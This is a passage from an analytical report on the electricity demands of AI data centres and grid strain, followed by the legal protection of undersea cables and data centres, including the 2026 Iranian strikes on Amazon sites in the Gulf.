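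The projections cover four cases, a central one and three alternatives. Electricity use in 2030 would be 833 terawatt-hours if AI spreads slowly and money runs short, 868 if efficiency improves faster, and 1,008 if demand takes off and suppliers can meet it. These figures range from 12% below the central case to 7% above it. By 2035 the range is much wider, from 942 to 1,637 terawatt-hours.

The range for 2030 looks too narrow for this industry. According to Spencer and Singh, the energy needed per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while newer uses such as agents and video can take hundreds or thousands of times more than a short text answer. The range is narrow because they expect shortages of chips and grid connections to hold back growth until 2030. In the highest case in the agency's 2025 report, consumption triples by 2030. The cases have no probabilities attached,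 so the true figure could fall outside them. By November the central forecast had risen to 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Some of the increase may be rounding, but the new figure is close to the top of the earlier report's range.

### Why a small share can strain a local grid

A grid has to match supply and demand at every moment, and each line has limited capacity. A 1-gigawatt data centre adds about 0.03% to the world's average electricity demand, but it would add a sixth to Ireland's peak demand of about 6 gigawatts. Data centres also cluster, so they already use 20 to 30% of the electricity in some states and metropolitan areas.

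The swings in power use that can reveal a training run also strain the grid. Spencer and Singh cite one group of servers whose demand rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. Gas turbines derived from jet engines are among the quicker types, but they take about a minute to change their output by half their capacity. Operators therefore need batteries to smooth the swings.

In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast where the strain will be worst. They gave a language model company reports, policy documents and news articles from 2015 to 2025, and asked it where Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would probably build. Positive language about investing in a region raised that region's score. The model also estimated the number of chips at each site, their power draw and their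 hours of use, which the researchers used to calculate electricity demand. In three scenarios, with demand from new AI sites growing by 15%, 25% or 35% a year, the six companies' total consumption rose from 118 terawatt-hours in 2024 to between 239 and 295 in 2030.

Chen and colleagues compared data-centre demand in each region with that region's generating capacity. They call the ratio a Power Stress Index, and treat a value above 0.25 as a sign that a region may need new transmission lines or extra supply at peak times. They project a value of nearly 0.5 for Ireland in 2030 and above 0.25 for Oregon. Virginia, Nebraska and Washington State are between 0.20 and 0.30, while Texas, Japan and Australia are below 0.10.

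The study gives stronger evidence that strain will be uneven than of how severe it will be in any one place. It relies on a language model's guesses about both the sites and the equipment in them, and one of the researchers works for Meta, whose plans the study covers. Ireland's high score is plausible, since data centres already used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024. Virginia's score is harder to interpret because the index counts only local generation, and the state buys power from its neighbours through a shared market.

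The result for Texas is the most doubtful. The state's large and varied power system can absorb more demand than most, but many companies besides the six in the study are building there. According to Spencer and Singh, large customers, mostly data centres, had asked the Texas grid operator for 63 gigawatts of connections by December 2024 and more than 230 gigawatts by January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. The agency's November report lists Texas among the places where planned data centres would need far more power than the grid can currently support.

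Such queues exaggerate future demand, because developers apply in several places but build in only one. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Speculative applications can still delay serious projects by years, because engineers have to study each one. When requests in the Canadian province of Alberta reached 16 gigawatts, more than its peak demand, the grid operator temporarily capped new connections at 1.2 gigawatts.

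### Power against chips, money and consent

Developers can build a data centre in one or two years. Of the other things they need, power takes the longest to get, according to Spencer and Singh's figures.

| What the developer needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| High-end memory for AI chips | Shortage until at least late 2027; a new factory takes about 2 years |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
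| Grid connection | 5 to 10 years in many places |

A developer facing a long wait for power in one place can build where it is available sooner, so long waits do not prove that electricity limits how much AI capacity the world can add. Moving does not get around a shortage of chips. Analysts whom Spencer and Singh cite estimate that memory makers can supply memory for at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. The agency's central forecast has the industry adding around 20 gigawatts a year by 2030. For the next year or so, then, even unlimited electricity would not let companies build much faster than the agency expects. Companies have also been finding power. According to Asianet Newsable, the 93 large AI sites the agency tracks grew tenfold in capacity in two years, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026.

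Chips therefore seem to limit the world's total AI computing capacity for now, while electricity largely determines where the chips go. Around 2028, electricity might start to limit total capacity as well, because new memory factories will open sooner than most new transmission lines.

Investors could stop the build-out before a shortage of electricity does. The leading cloud companies planned to spend $715 billion in 2026, nearly all the cash their businesses generate. An AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power station. Energy equipment accounts for only about a fifth of the investment, so developers can afford to pay far more than other customers to get power sooner.

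That is why many want their own gas turbines. Each turbine is available only 85 to 95% of the time, so a site with ten of them, each available 95% of the time, would have all ten ready only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Spencer and Singh estimate that a 1-gigawatt data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines to be as reliable as the grid. With the less dependable machines, its electricity would cost $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, compared with as little as $60 from the grid in states such as Texas. At 70% average load, the extra cost would be:

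1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 70% ≈ 6.1 million megawatt-hours a year

6.1 million × $120 to $160 ≈ $740 million to $980 million a year

In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt site $543 million, or about $5.4 billion for a one-gigawatt site. A developer could pay for expensive gas power for more than five years and still gain if it opened the site one year sooner. But a developer that has to wait five years for turbines gains nothing. In February 2026, satellite images showed that work had not started on three quarters of the planned on-site capacity the agency could track. Spencer and Singh expect on-site gas to cover only 6 to 13% of the growth in American data-centre capacity by 2030. Companies have since announced many more plants, and by August the agency had found plans for about 180 gigawatts of gas plants linked to American data centres, according to TRT Haber.

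Developers cannot always win local consent by paying for it. In the second quarter of 2025, objections and other obstacles blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion. Nearly all the local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026 also went against the industry, which won on election day only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained of electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These votes are a poor measure of national opinion, because towns seldom hold one unless a developer wants to build there. A no vote may also just move the project to the next county. But the agency found that 19 of 21 very large AI sites in the United States were within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, so developers will still have to deal with voters.

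The complaint about bills is harder to judge. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the agency's November analysis "does not yet show a clear relationship" between data-centre growth and electricity prices. A new customer can lower other customers' bills by sharing the cost of power stations and lines with spare capacity. If the utility has to build new ones and spreads the cost over everyone, households pay more. Regulators decide which of these happens, and residents have reason to want to know that decision before they vote.

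### What international talks can change

Governments can do more together about information, equipment and power lines that cross borders than about local approvals, since a summit cannot issue a building permit in Virginia or shorten the queue for grid connections in Texas.

The IEA mainly contributes information, since it has no power over companies or grids. Ministries without their own forecasters use its figures, and its staff present them at meetings. At an Asian Development Bank forum in June 2026, for example, Kauf (2026) summarised the bottlenecks for Asian officials in *Key questions on energy and AI*. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* advises governments to clear speculative projects out of the queues and charge data centres fairly for grid upgrades. It also suggests faster connections for operators that agree to cut their use when the grid is short.

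Better data would help with all of this. Google has published a figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text question, and OpenAI 0.34. Spencer and Singh calculate that ten billion questions a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each, would use only 3.6 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of what data centres use. No company that publishes such figures has said how much of its planned capacity is for training, video or agents, so planners cannot tell how firm the demand is. A group of governments could require the same figures from every company and give them to the agency. Companies would find it harder to threaten to move if all the main markets had this requirement.

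At their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, G7 leaders recognised that AI would put growing pressure on electricity grids and asked their ministers for a work plan on AI and energy. The energy ministers adopted one in Toronto that October. It commits members to cooperate, but does not require any of them to connect a data centre or to make companies disclose information.

The G7 could have more effect on the supply of equipment. GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan are three of the largest makers of gas turbines. The leading producers can make 50 to 60 gigawatts of turbines a year, and customers outside the United States placed nearly 60% of the orders in 2025. American developers are therefore competing with utilities in Asia and the Middle East. Manufacturers have been cautious about expanding because they remember years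 of weak demand, but governments might persuade them to expand faster by sharing forecasts and promising long-term orders. Talks about batteries would need to involve China, which has about 99% of the world's capacity to make the type used in most grid storage.

Neighbouring countries can also trade electricity. Singapore, which has little land for wind or solar farms, paused new data centres in 2019 and has since allowed only limited new capacity. It wants to import about 6 gigawatts of low-carbon power by 2035 from countries such as Indonesia and Malaysia. Each cross-border power line needs an agreement on price, on fees for countries in between and on who loses power first in a shortage. Exporters may hesitate, because selling power abroad can raise prices at home. For AI, it is often cheaper to build the data centre next to the power station and send the results by fibre, but the chips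 Singapore relied on would then be under another government's control.

At the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, about 80 countries backed a voluntary target to raise electricity's share of the world's final energy use, the energy that reaches consumers, from 23% to 35% by 2035. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) describes the aim as moving sectors that still depend on oil and gas to electricity. The target is much larger than anything data centres require. If total energy use stayed the same, electricity use would have to grow by about half:

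28,600 terawatt-hours × 35 ÷ 23 ≈ 43,500 terawatt-hours

That is an increase of about 14,900 terawatt-hours, roughly 20 times the growth the agency expects from data centres by 2035. The real increase would be smaller, because electric cars and heat pumps use less energy than the machines they replace. Data centres would still compete with these cars and heat pumps for transformers and grid connections. More than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, storage and large customers are already waiting to connect, and the agency thinks annual grid spending must rise by about half from $400 billion. The target is voluntary and provides no money for power lines, but a government that takes it seriously would have to build lines that data centres also need, so it could help them more than a statement about AI would.

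### Data centres where people have no electricity

More than 560 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. Giving each of them 50 kilowatt-hours a year, enough for a household to run some lights, phone chargers and a television, would take 28 terawatt-hours, nearly ten times what the agency expects all of Africa's data centres to use in 2030. Data centres use too little electricity to explain the continent's shortage.

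Supporters of data centres argue that they could help to end electricity shortages. Banks hesitate to finance a power station whose main customer is a utility that may not pay its bills. A data centre buys power day and night and can pay in dollars, which makes the loan safer. If the developer builds more capacity than the data centre needs, the utility can sell the rest to the public. Ethiopia's state utility tried something similar when it sold surplus hydropower to bitcoin miners for foreign currency. The utility stopped taking new miners in 2025 as the surplus ran out.

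Critics doubt that the power would reach poor households. The Mozal aluminium smelter, which opened in Mozambique in 2000, was the kind of large, steady customer that lenders like. For years it used more electricity than the rest of the country, while most Mozambicans had none. A power contract for a factory or data centre doesn't provide the local lines or small solar systems needed to connect villages, or make families able to afford the bills.

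Data centres can also compete directly with other users for electricity. In 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a geothermal data centre in Kenya that could eventually draw 1 gigawatt, while the country's peak demand is about 2.4 gigawatts. Kenya might gain if the project opened new geothermal wells, but if it took power from existing ones, the utility would have to replace cheap, steady electricity with more expensive power. Data centres also need an almost unbroken supply, so in a shortage the utility would be under pressure to cut off households first.

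Much of this depends on the terms of the contract. A government could require the developer to pay for new generation and to keep paying if it leaves, since a power station lasts for decades and the chips may last four years. It could also charge a fee on each megawatt-hour to help fund household connections. African governments would get better terms if they agreed among themselves on the minimum they would accept. The World Bank and the African Development Bank, which aim to connect 300 million Africans by 2030, could make such terms a condition of lending for the power lines a data centre needs.

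## Whether cables and data centres can be protected by agreement

A company that builds its data centre beside a distant power station needs cables to reach its customers. Ritmico (2026), in *Global partners advance plans to harden submarine cable networks*, reports that the undersea network has around 500 systems and is more than 1.7 million kilometres long. These cables carry more than 99% of international data traffic. Each cable comes ashore at a landing station, usually a small coastal building, where it joins the network on land. Agreements between governments can help considerably with accidents and slow repairs, but much less with attacks by a state at war.

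### What AI needs from a cable

Text takes up very little of a cable. A thousand-word answer is about 6,000 characters, or 48,000 bits, so a model that writes it in ten seconds sends roughly 5,000 bits a second:

10 billion bits per second ÷ 5,000 = 2 million answers at once on a 10-gigabit link

If a cable break in the Red Sea sent traffic on a 10,000-kilometre detour around Africa, a chatbot's reply would arrive only a tenth of a second later. A break would affect training even less, because the chips can keep working while the cable is down. Live speech is more sensitive to delay. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* calls delay the key obstacle to using AI in fast military operations, so armies try to put computing close to the fighting.

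The bigger problem is capacity, because when several cables break at once, AI services have to share the remaining ones with banks, video and everything else. Cables that run close together can easily break at the same time. According to the law firm Steptoe, about 90% of communications between Europe and Asia, and 17% of the world's data traffic, pass through the Bab al-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea.

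The Strait of Hormuz matters much less. The research firm TeleGeography estimates that the Hormuz cables carry less than 1% of international bandwidth. They matter mainly to the Gulf states, which also have connections over land, though perhaps not enough to replace them. Mauldin (2026), who works for TeleGeography, finds in *Navigating Hostile Waters* that Europe–Asia cables come no closer to Hormuz than about 900 miles. The National (2026) quotes the shipping data firm Windward, which called the Gulf the main remaining data link between Europe and Asia, but Mauldin's account is better because TeleGeography maps the cables.

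### Who may act when a ship breaks a cable

The first treaty to protect undersea cables dates from 1884. CIL (2011), a law centre in Singapore, reprints the text. The treaty makes it an offence to break a cable wilfully or through culpable negligence, and requires ships to stay at least a nautical mile from any vessel repairing one. A warship's officers may demand a suspect vessel's papers and write a report, but the courts of the country where the vessel is registered, its flag state, try the case. The treaty also leaves countries at war free to act as they like.

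The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea kept the offence and widened it. Every party must make it a crime for its ships and people to break a cable wilfully or negligently, unless they were trying to save lives or a ship. Which states can act depends on where the cable lies.

| Where the cable lies | Laying and repair | Who can act against damage |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea (up to 12 nautical miles from the coast) | The coastal state sets conditions | The coastal state |
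| Exclusive economic zone (up to 200 nautical miles) | Any state may lay cables, and the coastal state may not impede repairs, apart from reasonable measures to manage seabed resources | The flag state and the suspect's own state |
| High seas | Any state may lay cables | The flag state and the suspect's own state |

The 1982 convention left out the 1884 rule on stopping suspects, as NOAA, the US ocean agency, notes in *Submarine Cables*. The rule still applies between parties to the 1884 treaty, but Burnett (2011), in *The 1884 International Convention for Protection of Submarine Cables Provisions*, counted only 41 parties, of which only Australia and Japan were in the Asian region.

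The larger weakness is that both treaties rely on national laws and on flag states being willing to act. *Submarine Cables, Cybersecurity and International Law* finds that many countries never passed the law that the 1982 convention requires, and that many of the rest still have the weak penalties they adopted under the 1884 treaty. Lawyers have looked for ways around this. An article from The British Academy considers whether sabotage could count as piracy, which any country's navy may stop on the high seas. But piracy must be committed for private ends, which rules out sabotage carried out for a government.

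### Anchors in the Baltic, Taiwan and the Red Sea

Ships and natural events break 150 to 200 cables a year. Fishing gear and anchors cause 70 to 80% of these faults, according to Scientific American's *Iran’s cable threats expose the aging fleet that fixes the Internet*. Steptoe cites an industry estimate that about 1% are intentional. The true share is probably higher, since a saboteur can drag an anchor and call it an accident, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for sabotage to be a major cause.

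Finland has tested the law furthest. On Christmas Day 2024 the Eagle S, an oil tanker registered in the Cook Islands and linked to Russia, dragged its anchor across several cables in the Gulf of Finland. The Helsinki District Court dismissed the case against three officers in October 2025 because it found that Finnish criminal law did not apply. In August 2026, after the three men had left the country, an appeals court disagreed (The Record, *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*). It accepted that the anchor might first have fallen by accident. But the crew then falsely told the authorities that both anchors were up and sailed on for about 90 kilometres, cutting four more cables. The judges held that this was no longer an accident and that the crime took place in Finland, where people felt its effects.

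In the second case, the same district court convicted the captain and boatswain of the Fitburg in November 2026. The cargo ship had dragged its anchor for about 130 kilometres on 31 December 2025, crossing nine cables and a gas pipeline and damaging two of the cables. According to Helsinki Times' *Fitburg captain and boatswain sentenced to prison over Baltic Sea cable damage*, the captain received three and a half years in prison and the boatswain two years and ten months. The judges found that someone had lowered the anchor before the ship left Russian waters, and that both men knew it was dragging. The two men can still appeal.

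Neither case shows that Moscow gave an order. Officials from several countries on the North and Baltic seas told The Record in August that their governments were increasingly confident that the Baltic breaks were accidental. The Fitburg verdict came later and fits that view less well, though a crew can knowingly drag an anchor without instructions from a government. The Finnish rulings also leave a gap, because a captain whose anchor slips unnoticed outside territorial waters still answers only to the ship's flag state or his own country.

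In February 2023 two Chinese vessels cut both cables to Taiwan's Matsu islands within a week, leaving about 14,000 residents with barely any internet for some 50 days. Taiwan never showed that the crews did it deliberately. In June 2025 a Taiwanese court sentenced the Chinese captain of the Hong Tai 58, a freighter registered in Togo, to three years in prison for cutting a cable to the Penghu islands. The coast guard could seize that ship because the damage was close to shore. A month before that cable was cut, another freighter suspected of damaging a cable sailed on to South Korea after bad weather kept Taiwanese officers from boarding it.

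In 2024, Houthi forces from Yemen attacked a cargo ship in the Red Sea. The ship drifted for two weeks with its anchor down and damaged three cables before it sank. Nobody has shown that the Houthis were aiming at the cables. Four more cables failed in September 2025, and the industry's cable protection committee suspected a commercial ship's anchor. Microsoft rerouted Azure cloud traffic and warned customers to expect delays, so the service slowed but did not stop. Mauldin reports that the 2024 repairs took six months and that one of the four cables from 2025 was still out of service in March 2026.

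### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran hit data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Amazon confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third site, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supported the American military, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*.

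Cloud companies protect data by copying it between "availability zones", groups of buildings far enough apart that one fire or flood should not reach two of them. This protection failed when drones hit several zones. In September Amazon announced that it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its three zones in the Emirates, and that customers who had kept data only there had lost access to it. Markovic (2026) describes the loss as permanent in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work abroad before a second zone failed in April, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. A law that keeps data inside a small country can therefore make the data less safe, which strengthens the case for digital embassies.

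The Emirates are reconsidering their 5-gigawatt AI campus. Officials may spread the buildings across the country, put some underground and add drone interceptors. Spreading the buildings out would make the campus less useful for training the largest models, though it could still be used to run models that answer users' questions.

The evidence that the war damaged cables is much weaker. Khaleej Times' *UAE secures UN telecom condemnation of attack on civilian infrastructure* (2026) reports that a resolution by the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, mentions such damage in the Gulf, but the newspaper's account names no cable. Mauldin and Scientific American describe threats and delays rather than a break. Total Telecom reported that the French company Alcatel Submarine Networks had stopped laying a cable in the Gulf and that its ship was stranded in a Saudi port. In May, Iran's military spokesman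 said the government would charge fees for cables, and state-linked media suggested that Iranian firms should control their repair. Iran would have a weak claim to do this in the strait itself, because the cables there run through Omani waters.

### When an army may attack a data centre

Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) explains that the law of armed conflict treats an object as either civilian, and therefore protected, or a military objective. The law has no separate category for a building that serves both civilians and soldiers. An object becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. A data centre that runs an army's targeting software would probably qualify, but one that the army used to train a model last year and no longer uses would not. A contract between the army and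 the building's owner is not enough either, because the building itself has to be in military use or about to be.

Even when a site is a lawful military target, the attacker must take feasible precautions and may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Lawyers disagree about which damage counts as civilian harm. In the American and Israeli view, once part of a building is a lawful target, the attacker need not weigh damage to the rest of it. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count damage to servers that the attacker knows to be purely civilian. If a hospital and an air force keep servers in the same building, only the Red Cross view would require the attacker to weigh damage to the hospital's servers.

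Nobody has published evidence that any army used the data centres Iran hit. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if no army used them or was about to. Iranian state television said the aim was to "identify the role" of the centres in supporting the enemy, but the law requires an attacker to establish that role before attacking.

Governments could lower the risk by keeping military work out of commercial data centres, as South Korea does with its own defence data centre, but a promise to do so would be as hard to verify as a limit on AI training. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament institute, adds that an army's cloud may run in a neutral country, so attacks on data centres could draw neutral countries into a war.

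Companies are unlikely to be compensated. After the United States cut a British company's telegraph cables around Cuba during its war with Spain in 1898, a tribunal ruled that it owed the company nothing because cutting them was a legitimate act of war. According to Tech Policy Press, claims over the 2026 strikes would probably fail for the same reason. But the precedent would not help Iran if the data centres were civilian, since striking them would not have been a legitimate act of war.

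### What governments have agreed since 2024

In September 2024 the United States presented the New York Joint Statement on undersea cables at the UN. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement on the Security and Resilience of Undersea Cables* (2024) lists 17 endorsers, including the European Union, Japan and several Pacific islands, and the number soon reached about 30. According to BMDV, the German transport and digital ministry, the statement's nine principles cover secure design, repair and maintenance, and encourage choosing "lower-risk" operators. China took this preference as aimed at its companies. Global Times' *US politicization of undersea cables opposed* (2024) reported that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of turning cables into a political and security issue.

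The ITU took a broader approach. In 2024 it set up an advisory body with the industry's cable protection committee, under Portuguese and Nigerian chairs. Participants from more than 70 countries agreed on guidance in Porto in February 2026, and the body approved its final report in July. IT-Online's *Landmark report aims to strengthen submarine cable resilience* (2026) lists the priorities, which include simpler permits, better monitoring, more varied routes and help for small islands and poor countries that depend on a few cables.

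The Gulf war led to quicker but more political texts. The UN Security Council condemned attacks on civilian infrastructure in March. In the spring the ITU's Council adopted by consensus the Emirati resolution that mentions cable damage, while a rival Iranian draft failed. The Council asked the organisation's leaders to monitor attacks on networks.

At the ITU's plenipotentiary conference, held every four years and hosted by Doha in November 2026, the 179 participating states agreed to make cables, land networks and satellites more resilient. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (IT-Online, 2026) lists the means as cooperation, shared practices, research and technical help. These can give a regulator in a small country a model permit to copy, but the ITU cannot make a coastal state issue one or pay for a repair ship.

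### Faster repairs or trusted suppliers

Universal rules address the most common problem, which is that ships break cables by accident and repairs take too long. Fewer than 20 ships in the world do only repairs, and nearly two thirds of the maintenance fleet will be close to retirement by 2040. Repair ships can wait a month or more for permission to enter a country's waters. Only one repair ship was inside the Gulf when the war began to threaten the cables there.

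Repair time matters more than it seems. Suppose a country has two cables and each breaks once every five years. If repairs take two weeks, each is out of service about 0.8% of the time, and both are out together for about half an hour a year on average. If repairs take five months, as in the Red Sea, each is out 8.3% of the time:

0.083 × 0.083 ≈ 0.7%, or about two and a half days a year

If two cables fail independently, repairs that take 11 times as long make a complete outage almost 120 times as common. The risk of an outage is higher where one anchor can cut both cables.

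The law of the sea already has a useful rule for archipelagic states such as Indonesia, which must let owners repair existing foreign cables that cross their waters without landing, once they have received notice. Governments could extend that duty to territorial seas and set a deadline for permits. Burnett proposes an even smaller change, adding the 1884 treaty's one-mile distance to the modern collision rules, which only require fishing boats to keep out of the way of cable ships. France has kept the old distance in its own law, and in 2009 a French court ordered 11 fishermen to pay damages for obstructing cable ships to extract money. Rules like these would not have reopened the Red Sea to repair ships, because simpler paperwork would not have removed the Houthi threat.

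Supporters of trusted suppliers worry that a company under a rival's control could copy data, install hidden access or refuse to make repairs. Iran's idea of handing repairs to its own firms shows that the fear about repairs is reasonable. The San Francisco Declaration, which counts communications networks as critical infrastructure, reflects the same concern about hostile control.

The evidence that excluding suppliers makes cables safer is weak. Excluding a supplier does not protect a cable from anchors. In the best-documented case of mass tapping, which leaked papers revealed in 2013, Britain's signals intelligence agency copied data from cables that landed in Britain without having to build them. Encryption protects the content of messages regardless of who made the cable. *What lies beneath* (Mehboob, 2024) also criticises the New York statement for concentrating on national security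 while leaving out deep-sea mining.

Excluding Chinese suppliers also has drawbacks. Reuters reported in 2023 that American pressure had helped the US company SubCom beat the Chinese company HMN Tech to the contract for SeaMeWe-6, a cable from Singapore to France, although HMN Tech's bid had been about a third below SubCom's first offer. Chinese state telecoms companies then planned a rival cable. A second cable adds capacity, but it improves resilience much less if it follows the same narrow route. In March 2026 SeaMeWe-6 was still delayed because the Red Sea was unsafe, and the war with Iran had obstructed a possible detour through the Gulf.
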